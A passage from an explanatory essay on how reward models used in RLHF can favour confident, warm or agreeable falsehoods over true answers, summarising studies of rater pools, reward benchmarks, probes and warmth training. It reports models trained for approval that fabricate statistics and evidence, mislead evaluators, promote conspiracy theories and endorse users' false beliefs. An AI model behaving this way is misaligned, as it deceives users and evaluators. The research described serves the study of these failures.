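Real pools of raters probably include people who look things up and people who don't. Suppose that raters who check prefer the curt correction about coughing to the warm falsehood 95% of the time, and that the rest prefer it only 10% of the time. If 70% of the pool checks, the correction wins

$$0.7 \times 0.95 + 0.3 \times 0.10 = 69.5\%$$

of comparisons, and the fitted score puts it ahead by 0.82. If only 40% check, it wins 44% and trails by 0.24. The learned reward now favours the falsehood, although four in ten raters looked up the facts and nearly always chose correctly. The break-even point is 47% checkers.

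Hardly anyone in this pool is indifferent between the two answers, even though the correction trails by only 0.24. A reward model fitted only to the checkers' choices would put the correction ahead by 2.94, while one fitted to everyone else's would put it behind by 2.20. The single score combines the two groups and doesn't show that they disagree. Training then magnifies the deficit. If the starting model gives both answers equally often, a chatbot trained at $\beta = 5$ tells the man to keep coughing 77% of the time.

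Differences between raters that the data don't record can also change the ranking in a less obvious way. According to Lang and colleagues, Siththaranjan and colleagues analysed in 2023 what happens when the learning algorithm lacks relevant information such as the identity of the raters. With three or more answers, the one that most raters prefer in a direct comparison need not get the higher score, because a mixed pool doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry rule even if each group in it does. If every pair of answers comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores $r_i$ satisfy

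$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij},$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of comparisons in which answer $i$ beats answer $j$. The left side grows with $r_i$, so the scores rank the answers by their total wins against all the others. In voting theory this is the Borda count.

In this version of the hypothetical, 60% of raters check the answers, and there is also a rude version of the falsehood, which gives the same advice and tells the man to stop whining. As before, raters who check pick the correction over either falsehood 95% of the time, and raters who don't check pick it 10% of the time. Both groups prefer the warm falsehood to the rude one 90% of the time.

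| Answer | Against the correction | Against the warm falsehood | Against the rude falsehood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curt correction | – | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Warm falsehood | 0.39 | – | 0.90 | 1.29 |
| Rude falsehood | 0.39 | 0.10 | – | 0.49 |

The correction beats the warm falsehood in 61% of direct comparisons, yet the warm falsehood scores about 0.1 higher because it easily beats the rude version, for reasons unrelated to truth. With the rude version in the data, at least 63% of raters have to check before the correction scores highest. Without it, 47% would be enough. A developer who recorded which raters had checked could avoid the problem by fitting the reward model only to those raters' choices.

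### What raters approve of

Raters often have little chance to check whether an answer is true. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) notes that crowdsourced feedback frequently comes from untrained, anonymous users who may spend about a minute on a judgement. It cites earlier findings that evaluators overlook subtle errors and approve flawed answers that are assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023), sycophantic (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) or verbose (Kabir and colleagues, 2023). Because an assertive tone systematically influences the labels, a reward model can learn to reward it.

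DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, goes further, arguing that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and favour polished, confident answers, so RLHF produces what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, or speech indifferent to whether it is true. He mentions a 2023 comparison in which evaluators preferred a chatbot's answers to patients' questions over those of physicians, although nobody had separately assessed the answers' accuracy. DeVilling offers no data of his own, and "indifferent" overstates the case. In the mixed pool, the reward responds to truth whenever some raters check, and if enough of them do, it gives truth priority. Even raters who cannot check reject falsehoods they happen to recognize.

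*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) tests this more directly by giving one model, GPT-5.4-mini, four personas. One had no special instructions, and an "objective" persona was told to put accuracy before agreement but remain respectful. A "soft-sycophantic" persona looked for merit in the user's views and disagreed only gently, while a "hard-sycophantic" one put agreement before accuracy. On TruthfulQA, with a simulated user who kept pushing for a different answer, accuracy was 81.9% for the objective persona, 59.6% for the model without special instructions and 8.7% for the hard-sycophantic persona.

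About 200 people then discussed policy questions with one of the personas, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics. Another 198 wrote emails using feedback from a persona. Participants rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and as less trustworthy than the model without instructions. The final emails did not differ significantly in quality between personas, so the lower ratings did not reflect worse results on that task.

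A reward built on these ratings would penalize the persona that best resisted pressure to give false answers. But the accuracy figures and the ratings come from different tasks, and nobody rated a false answer to a factual question. Participants may have disliked the objective persona's manner more than its regard for facts. The ratings didn't rise steadily as accuracy fell. Neither sycophantic persona scored significantly higher than the model without instructions, even though the hard-sycophantic one abandoned almost every correct answer under pressure. But with about 50 people per persona in each study, a small difference could have gone undetected.

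Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, collected ratings of misleading factual arguments. They asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and only 2% as true. The first experiment had 1,092 participants and used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. Arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The two effects did not differ significantly in size.

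Participants who had talked to the promoting chatbot rated it higher than the debunking chatbot's participants rated theirs, both for telling them something new (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and for the strength of its arguments (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5). They also found it more collaborative. The two groups judged their chatbots about equally unbiased. Yet 26.5% of the promoting chatbot's checkable claims were clearly false, compared with 11.8% of the debunking chatbot's. The pattern was similar with the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards did not stop it from promoting conspiracies.

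Participants did not compare the two chatbots side by side, but their ratings allow a rough estimate of how such comparisons would affect a reward. If ratings of argument strength are normally distributed, a random participant's rating of the promoting chatbot would exceed a random participant's rating of the debunking one about 59% of the time. In a Bradley-Terry fit, that gives the promoting chatbot a reward lead of 0.37, which becomes odds of more than 6 to 1 at $\beta = 5$. The ratings partly reflect agreement, because participants had chosen theories they found half credible, so the promoting chatbot supported their judgement while the debunking one challenged it. A reward model trained on these ratings would learn the effects of argument strength and agreement without distinguishing them.

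These findings also suggest that asking raters for a separate correctness score would not solve the problem on its own, because a person who finds an argument strong and sees no bias in it has little reason to mark it incorrect.

### Training a model to win approval

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a chatbot better at convincing people without making it more accurate. Their evaluators judged only correctness and were paid more for correct judgments, so a preference for pleasant answers can't directly explain the results. In one task, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, who could consult the story, had three minutes per question to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, a model wrote a program and ten students had ten minutes to test it. The researchers knew whether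 each answer or program was correct.

For the story questions, they trained the model against two reward models, one fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments and the other to the preferences of users of the website Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to fit a reward model for programming, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It also correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) nearly as well as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63), and better than actual correctness did (0.49).

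In all three setups, training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted but barely changed the share that were correct. The false positive rate in the last column is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, counting only cases where the model was wrong both before and after training.

| Setup | Rise in approval (points) | False positive rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
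| Stories, reward from verdicts on arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The arguments became more consistent and their invented evidence more plausible. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The faulty programs became harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues used actual correctness as the training signal instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often.

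Other researchers later examined the code and found that the reward models never received the story in the story task. The model in training received only the beginning, which GPT-4o judged too little to determine the answer in about 88% of cases. Training could hardly have rewarded correct answers when neither model had the information to identify them. For the Chatbot Arena setup, the researchers gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed around 50% in the original experiment.

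When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so much of the gain came from access to the story. But in that test the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, which suggests that the original effect also depended on the older model or its prompts. Wen's group replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check long documents. The re-analysis also found that the training code had cut off roughly a third of the programming problems, but it did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model.

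The dispute is mostly about how realistic the setup was. The two outcomes fit the identification argument well. Both reward models return a single number, but one without access to the story can only score how plausible an argument sounds, while one with access can score whether the argument is right. The original figures are therefore weak evidence about RLHF in general, but they are relevant where raters and reward models lack the means to check, as when a chatbot cites a document nobody opens.

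Other experiments have rewarded persuasion on purpose. In the political study described earlier, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, this raised persuasiveness and lowered accuracy by similar amounts. The study fine-tuned GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would move a listener's opinion, and used that prediction as the reward. At each turn, a chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest prediction. This method, called best-of-N selection, left the chatbot's own weights unchanged. It raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter model from about 6 to 9 percentage points, roughly the same as that of a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. For models that their developers had already trained extensively, the average gain was only 0.63 points, perhaps because their drafts were too similar to offer much choice.

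The selected replies contained more factual claims, 1.15 more per conversation in the open models. Across the study's prompting strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. At that rate, the extra claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points gained, so the reward model must also have favored other features. Its training did not penalize false claims, which can persuade a listener as well as true ones.

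*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* examines what a reward for belief change favours, using criminal trials held in London between 1674 and 1913. A small language model plays the prosecutor and a larger one plays the juror. The prosecutor may use only the evidence on a fixed list, so invented evidence is easy to spot. The paper classifies 42 persuasive strategies and measures how strongly each is associated with a shift in the juror's belief, after allowing for the strength of the case. Inventing evidence, misrepresenting it and pressing the juror to change its mind were among the most effective strategies, but logical argument was also associated with larger shifts. Because the reward doesn't distinguish honest from dishonest means, training can reinforce whichever is easier to find.

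After the prosecutors trained against an initially sceptical juror, almost every game contained false information, compared with 73% after training against a neutral juror. The trained prosecutors also became worse at recognizing fabrications, even though the fabrications had become more obvious. Improving a model's ability to detect them did not reliably make it more honest. Combining guidance on acceptable strategies with a penalty for dishonest ones gave the best balance between persuasion and honesty. The juror in these experiments was a language model, and human listeners may respond differently.

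### When the truth is more convincing

True answers have an advantage when people are persuaded by facts. Earlier work had found that conspiracy believers became substantially less convinced after talking to a chatbot that argued against their theory. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why by changing one feature at a time, in two experiments with 2,193 participants. The effect persisted when they told participants in advance that the chatbot would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, halved the length of the replies, replaced the conversation with a single message, or instructed the chatbot to inform rather than persuade. It weakened substantially only when they instructed the chatbot to persuade without evidence or arguments.

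Larger changes in belief were associated with factual argument, not with rapport, storytelling or appeals to empathy. For these participants, persuasiveness depended little on warmth, and a reward for changing their minds would have favoured relevant facts. Such a reward could help a true answer that presents good evidence, but it would be less likely to help the curt correction about coughing, which presents almost none.

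However, the conspiracy-promoting chatbots worked in much the same way, by supplying what looked like evidence. In their third experiment, with 818 participants, Pelrine and his co-authors instructed the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it promoted a theory, 5.9% of its claims were clearly false, down from 22.8% in the previous experiment without the instruction. The effect of promotion on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.55. The debunking effect went from 12.9 points to 10.98, a change that was not statistically significant.

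Without the instruction, the debunking chatbot was not clearly more persuasive on average than the promoting one, but with it, debunking was more than twice as effective. A reward for persuasion might also favour true conclusions if it came with an effective check on accuracy. Even so, the promoting chatbot still raised belief by 4.55 points in theories that were nearly all false, using claims that averaged 85.6 out of 100 for accuracy. A speaker can mislead by selecting true facts, and a score that checks claims one by one would miss much of this.

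Truth also showed some signs of an advantage without added instructions. In the first experiment, 16% of participants shifted their belief by at least 40 points when the chatbot debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted the theory. A follow-up conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below its starting level. So a rating taken immediately after a misleading conversation may differ considerably from one taken after the rater has seen a correction.

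In debate experiments, the rater hears that other side before giving a verdict. Wen's group took some of its human verdicts from a 2024 project by Khan, Hughes and colleagues, whose main finding is the title of their paper, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The judges in that project couldn't read the full story either, but in the debates they heard arguments for both answers, and a tool marked which quotations came from the text. The reward models in Wen's story task had neither an opposing argument nor a quotation check, so an invented quotation could raise the score as much as a real one.

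## Do reward models rank true answers above well-written false ones?

Researchers can test a reward model without training a chatbot on it. They give it a true answer and a false one to the same prompt and check which scores higher. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, ran an early test of this kind on the reward model Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2.

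"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's own views. A logistic model then predicted the raters' choices from a weighted sum of these features. It got 71.3% of new choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors, but truthfulness also raised an answer's chances. No single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Because the model adds the features' effects together, two or three pleasing features could outweigh truthfulness.

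Sharma and colleagues compared convincing answers that confirmed a user's misconception with answers that corrected it. Human raters and the reward model tended to favour the correction, but both chose the sycophantic answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

A newer analysis suggests that preference data favours agreement unevenly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three preference datasets, including Anthropic's, taking into account whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A reward model that learns from such data to favour agreement will therefore often score answers correctly, which makes the tendency harder to remove.

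### Picking the accurate answer out of four

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with a factual accuracy section of 475 questions, taken from real conversations with chatbots. Each question comes with four answers, only one of them accurate, and a reward model passes if it gives that one the highest score. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time.

The wrong answers came from a range of language models. Some contain mistakes that a model made while trying to answer correctly. For slightly more than half of the questions, the researchers instructed a model to make subtle factual mistakes. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the most accurate answer in each set of four. The researchers discarded the roughly 30% of sets on which the two models disagreed.

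Reward models did worst when all the wrong answers contained natural errors. Malik and colleagues infer that reward models are good at detecting planted errors, but they don't explain why. A plausible reason is that a model told to make a mistake has to write something it would normally be unlikely to write, whereas a natural error is something a model was likely to write. A reward model is usually a language model trained on similar text, so it may have learned the same misconception.

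The benchmark also labels a false answer as correct if GPT-4o and Claude both repeat the same misconception. If only one of them does, the benchmark probably excludes the question, and loses many of the hardest cases this way. The scores may therefore overstate how well reward models detect false answers.

LMUnit, a 72-billion-parameter AI judge, has the highest factuality score in the published results, at 87.2%. Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter reward model with a single output, scored 84.6%, up from 69.9% for its predecessor. Claude Opus 4 scored 82.7% as a judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 67.4%. So even strong reward models gave a false answer the top score on about one question in seven.

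Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, whose scores varied with the training data. They used different starting models and datasets, but always the Bradley-Terry formula. Among the reward models that started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 Instruct, the best one trained on the Tulu dataset, which contains 270,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4o, scored 75.4% on factuality. The best one trained on the Skywork dataset, which contains 80,000 comparisons selected from existing collections, scored 62.5%. The order reversed on a test of whether answers stay on topic, with 76.2% for Tulu and 92.3% for Skywork. These models share a starting point and return a single number, so the scalar output cannot explain the 13-point gap in factuality. However, part of the gap may reflect GPT-4o's own opinions, because it judged the Tulu comparisons and also produced the first round of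 benchmark labels.

Another section of the benchmark, which also bears on readability, asks questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one, and if the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers. The three models with the best overall results scored between 81 and 91 out of 100 on this section, so the scores they give to true and false answers often form separate bands for such questions. But the questions are easy, style hardly varies between the answers, and the test never compares scores across prompts. It gives no reason to think that one threshold would separate true from false answers to different questions.

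### The same content in a different style

RewardBench 2 does not control the style of its factual answers, but *RM-Bench* (2024) varies style deliberately. Each prompt has a better answer and a worse one, each written in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Matching every version of the better answer with every version of the worse one gives nine pairings. The better answer has the richer style in "Easy" pairings, the styles match in "Normal" ones, and the worse answer has the richer style in "Hard" ones. For example, a Hard pairing could set a one-line correction about coughing against a long, formatted article recommending it. The benchmark covers chat, code, mathematics and safety, and some of the safety prompts concern whether a model should refuse, so not every pairing is about truth.

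In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model from Google's Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter language model, and then tried to make it less sensitive to style.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

With the original data, the reward model scored below chance on the Hard pairings. Converting the percentages to log-odds allows a rough comparison of substance and style. When the two answers match in style, the log-odds of the better one ranking higher are 0.88. A richer style adds about 1.13 if the better answer has it and subtracts about 1.13 if the worse one does. These are averages over very different prompts, but they suggest that length and formatting together influenced the ranking more than the difference in quality did.

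Wang and colleagues trace the problem partly to the data. According to earlier work they cite, the preferred answer in public datasets is the longer one 56 to 63% of the time, and reward models turn this mild imbalance into a strong one. To correct it, they estimated how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's errors on the Easy and Hard pairings. They then gave more weight to pairs that would improve Hard accuracy at the expense of Easy accuracy, and retrained the model.

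Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. In log-odds, the effect of style dropped from 1.13 to 0.38, while that of substance changed only from 0.88 to 0.80. The new weights made the model less sensitive to style but did not help it recognize the better answer. Because the method used RM-Bench as its target, some of the gain may also be specific to that benchmark. The original result of 42.4% comes from one training recipe and is not the state of the art. Wang and colleagues credit another group with the greatest robustness to length and formatting so far, which it achieved by selecting 26 million training pairs from a pool of 40 million.

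### Hedged truths and agreeable falsehoods

Confidence makes an answer persuasive more directly than formatting does. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of confidence on five reward models, including the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2, which led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time.

Researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers and compared these with wrong answers stated flatly. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the leading reward model scored the hedged correct answer higher only 46.3% of the time. On school mathematics, it did so 26.5% of the time. Averaged over all models and datasets, hedging reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 points. The hedge slightly changes what an answer claims, but a hesitant true answer is still more accurate than a confident false one, so scoring it lower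 clearly puts confidence ahead of accuracy.

Fein and colleagues also found that attempts to remove one bias can create its opposite. They paired wrong solutions to mathematics problems with correct ones, first at ordinary length and then at almost three times that length. An older reward model based on DeBERTa, a language model from Microsoft, ranked the correct solution higher 49.5% of the time when it was ordinary length and 83.7% when it was longer. For a newer reward model from the Allen Institute, the rate fell from 81.2% to 56.2%. The newer models' developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

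To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues used only questions where a reward model scored the correct option highest. They then added a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer. With that sentence added, Skywork-Reward-V2 favoured the user's wrong answer in 30.8% of cases, and the other models did so in 23.7% to 63.3%. Such reversals produce a reward tilt if they raise the average score of agreeable falsehoods above that of corrections.

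Current reward models therefore usually rank true answers above false ones, but hedging or a user's mistaken opinion often reverses that order, even on questions with a known answer and no emotional stakes.

### What the score leaves out

A reward model that ranks a false answer first may still represent internally that the answer is false. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) starts from the weighted sum that produces the score, $r = w^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the network's final vector, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. In an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, $h$ has 4,096 entries and the score is a single number, so the score can omit much of the information in $h$.

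Researchers look for such information with linear probes. To build one, as *LUMOS* (2026) does for language models, they collect a correct and an incorrect answer to each of many questions, feed them through the network, and record the vector at the last word of each answer. They then fit a second list of weights to predict from this vector whether the answer is correct. The probe is a weighted sum like the score, but its weights are fitted to predict correctness rather than preference.

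The earlier reward, $0.2T + 1.2S$, scores a kind falsehood above an unkind truth. If $T$ and $S$ are separate entries of $h$, a probe that reads only the $T$ entry still identifies every true answer. This would hold even if the weight on $T$ were 0 and truth had no direct effect on the score.

In real networks a concept rarely occupies a single entry. It usually corresponds to a direction, which is a particular combination of entries. If $p$ is a direction of length 1, researchers can remove it from the vector and compute the new score:

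$$h' = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p, \qquad r' = r - (p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p).$$

Moving along a direction $p$ changes the score only if $p$ overlaps with the weights $w$, meaning that $w^{\top}p$ is not zero. So finding a direction that predicts truth doesn't show that the reward depends on it.

Nadaf measured several such overlaps in an earlier Skywork model using the cosine, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The cosines between the directions for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity ranged from 0.53 to 0.92. Moving an answer along the correctness direction would therefore also move it towards verbosity. Of six further concepts, agreement overlapped most with the score weights, with a cosine of 0.34.

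These results are less informative than they look. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, but both had positive cosines with the score weights (0.26 and 0.25), so their directions probably share a component that has little to do with either concept. When Nadaf added each direction to the network's activations, the score rose by about 2.9 times the cosine for all six concepts. A linear readout produces this proportionality automatically, so the result adds little independent evidence. The same model strongly penalized sycophancy in a separate test, but that test had only two pairs of answers.

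Nadaf's main finding is that the parts of a network that appear to contribute most to the score are not the parts that affect it most when changed. In one helpfulness example, the last three layers supplied much of the weighted sum, but replacing their activations with those from the rejected answer had almost no effect. Replacing the activations in the earliest layers changed the score substantially. Across three such examples, the correlation between a component's apparent contribution and its measured effect averaged −0.26. Reading the activations alone therefore cannot establish what determines the reward.

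The library also compares Skywork with ArmoRM, a reward model that predicts 19 separate qualities before combining them. In Skywork, nearly the same ten components contributed most to every type of comparison, with an overlap of 0.82 to 1, compared with 0.43 to 0.67 in ArmoRM. Training on separate scores may lead a network to process qualities more separately, but the models also differ in other ways.

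### Removing a bias from the score

Fein and colleagues changed the reward models' activations directly, without retraining the models. For hedging, they averaged the final vectors of many hedged answers, subtracted the average for the same answers without the hedge, and removed the resulting direction using the formula above.

After this change, the leading Skywork model scored the hedged correct answer above the unhedged wrong one in 73.0% of cases on MMLU, up from 46.3%. On mathematics the figure rose from 26.5% to 68.1%. Removing the length direction raised the Allen Institute model's accuracy on long correct solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%. Similar corrections reduced a preference for answers in certain list positions, though not in every model. Removing several biases together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

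This is strong evidence that scores combine qualities that the network represents at least partly separately. The intervention only removed something from the final vector, so the vector must already have contained the information that separates correct from incorrect answers. The score had obscured that information by weighting confidence or length too heavily.

The same approach failed for sycophancy. Fein and colleagues removed the direction that separates agreement with the user from disagreement. On a collection of reasoning tasks called BigBench, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Qwen then favoured users' wrong suggestions 16.0% of the time, down from 36.5%. But when the reward model was initially wrong and the user was right, it favoured the user's answer 16.8% of the time, down from 57.0%. With the Allen Institute model on mathematics, agreement with wrong suggestions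 rose from 75.6% to 88.7%, and agreement with right ones fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. The direction represented agreement in general, which a reward model should sometimes favour because users are often right.

A more precise correction would need a direction that distinguishes agreement with a false claim from agreement with a true one. Fein and colleagues looked for one by training a linear classifier on the final vectors. The AUC in the table is the probability that the classifier gives a random example from one group a higher value than a random example from the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

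| Reward model | Favours the user's wrong answer | AUC for true against false agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 0.77 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 0.57 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 0.61 |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 0.49 |

The same kind of classifier scored between 0.81 and 1 for hedging and length, but four of the five models here barely separate true from false agreement. The model with the best separation also resisted users' errors most often, and the one with the worst separation resisted them least often. We would expect this if the missing information were part of the problem, but with only five models it could easily be a coincidence.

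The information may still be in the network despite the low values. The classifier examined only the final layer, and it had to find one rule for all questions, which is harder than telling two answers to the same question apart. But if the final vector contains no linear signal that separates true from false agreement, a repair that adjusts only the last layer's weights cannot create one.

### Does the network register that a claim is false?

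Studies of language models that write answers have found such a signal. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, focusing on attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Pandey ranked the heads by how differently they respond to true and false statements. Using different questions, Pandey also ranked them by how they respond to users with right and wrong opinions. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings.

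Pandey then silenced the shared heads in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's rate of agreeing with users' false beliefs rose from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy in judging isolated statements barely changed, going from 69% to 70%. The heads apparently carry an error signal that helps the model resist a mistaken user, although it can still judge statements without them. "Know" in the title refers only to this measurable signal, not to awareness.

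Training can reduce sycophancy without removing the signal. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has the same base as Llama-3.1-70B but received different later training. Its sycophancy rate was 3.5%, compared with 39% for the earlier model, but the share of top heads common to both tasks fell only from 79% to 71%. Agreement on matters of opinion, where no answer is false, used some of the same heads but produced an almost unrelated direction in the activations, which makes it less likely that the heads simply detect disagreement.

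Reward models usually start as language models of this kind, and Pandey found overlapping heads even in a base model without chatbot training, so the signal may survive when developers turn a language model into a reward model. Fein and colleagues found weak separation, but they examined the final layer at the end of the answer, while Pandey examined heads throughout the network at the end of the prompt. Both results could hold if the signal is present in the middle of the network and fades before the model computes the score. A developer would then have to read the signal from an earlier layer or retrain the reward model.

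No published study appears to have fitted a truth probe to a reward model and compared it with the model's score. The closest evidence is indirect. Sharma and colleagues began the Claude 2 reward model's input with a dialogue in which the user asks for truthful answers. The same network then selected more truthful answers from a set of samples than it did without the dialogue. It must therefore have been able to use information about truth that its ordinary score did not fully reflect.

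A direct test would have to avoid several problems found in language models. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) cites one project in which a truth direction worked across subjects, and another in which probes worked on similar tasks but failed on very different ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn to do the task itself instead of revealing what the network encodes. A probe from the original language model might also fail on the reward model. *Honesty Is a Race* cites a case where reinforcement learning preserved the information but rotated the direction that encoded it.

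The choice of examples matters most when probing a reward model for truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows that if the true answer and the expected answer coincide in every training example, a truth probe is identical to an expected-answer probe. Similarly, if raters prefer the true answer in every example, a probe of a reward model may detect approval instead of truth. As with preference data, the remedy is to include blunt truths and pleasing falsehoods. Researchers could then remove the direction the probe finds and measure the scores again. If the probe was accurate but the scores barely changed, the reward model would represent truth separately without rewarding it.

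## How are false beliefs handled when the user is upset?

Most of the reward-model tests above used calm questions with known answers. When a user is upset and wrong about something, a good reply acknowledges the feeling and corrects the claim. Emotional validation means acknowledging that a person's feelings make sense, which doesn't require agreeing with what they believe. But when a reward model gives each reply a single score, sympathy can raise that score even if the reply doesn't correct the claim.

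### Four replies to one user

*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who insists that the Earth is flat and whose peers have just humiliated him for it. A warm reply that corrects him might be: "I'm sorry they laughed at you. That hurts. The Earth is round, though, and you can see its curved shadow on the Moon during a lunar eclipse." A cold reply that corrects him would keep only the part about the Earth. A warm reply that endorses his belief might be: "I'm sorry they laughed at you. You're right, the Earth is flat, and it took courage to say so." A warm reply that evades the question might be: "I'm sorry they laughed at you. People have argued about the shape of the Earth for a long time, and it's good to think for yourself."

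In the table, $T$ and $S$ are accuracy and social acceptability, as before, and $C$ is 1 if the reply corrects the user's claim and 0 otherwise. The acceptability scores are hypothetical and assume that even a gentle contradiction loses some goodwill, which would fit Naveed and Fain's finding that people rated the accuracy-first persona as less respectful.

| Reply | $T$ | $C$ | $S$ | $T + 0.4S$ | $C + 0.4S$ |
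|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and correcting | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Cold and correcting | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| Warm and endorsing | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Warm and evasive | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.32 | 0.32 |

With $T + 0.4S$, the evasive reply gets the highest reward because it makes no false claim and contradicts nobody. A larger weight on $T$ would not change this, because the evasive reply and the warm correction both get full marks for accuracy. The developer has to reward the correction itself, which requires a judge who notices the user's claim and knows it is false.

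Written instructions can tell an AI judge to separate a user's feelings from the user's claims, but a reward model fitted to overall preferences receives no such instructions. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) asks a judge whether a reply to a user with psychosis validates the delusion, and specifies that phrases such as "you sound scared" do not count as validation. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) uses one prompt to ask which of two replies is more emotionally validating, and another to ask about accepting the user's framing.

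Language models also confuse recognizing a belief with checking whether it is true. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes. When X was false, the models answered correctly only 48.3% of the time, averaged over four common ways of stating a belief. Telling them not to fact-check raised this to 80.7%. The models could apparently do the task, but often answered whether X was true instead. None of the statements were emotional, but the error would matter in a reply to the flat-earther, where the model has to show that it understood his belief before disagreeing with him.

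### Training chatbots to sound warm

The largest experiment on warmth and accuracy comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations in a warmer style, with instructions to preserve the meaning and the facts. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) to imitate the rewritten replies. The study shows how learning to write warmly affects a chatbot, but it did not train or test a reward model, so it doesn't show how one would score warm replies.

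The original and warm versions of each model then answered questions about general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and conspiracy theories (Disinfo). The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35% across tasks. Warmth training raised error rates by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on Disinfo and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points in a regression that adjusted for differences between tasks and models.

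The researchers also added sentences to the questions. Some expressed an emotion, and others stated a wrong answer as the user's belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France.

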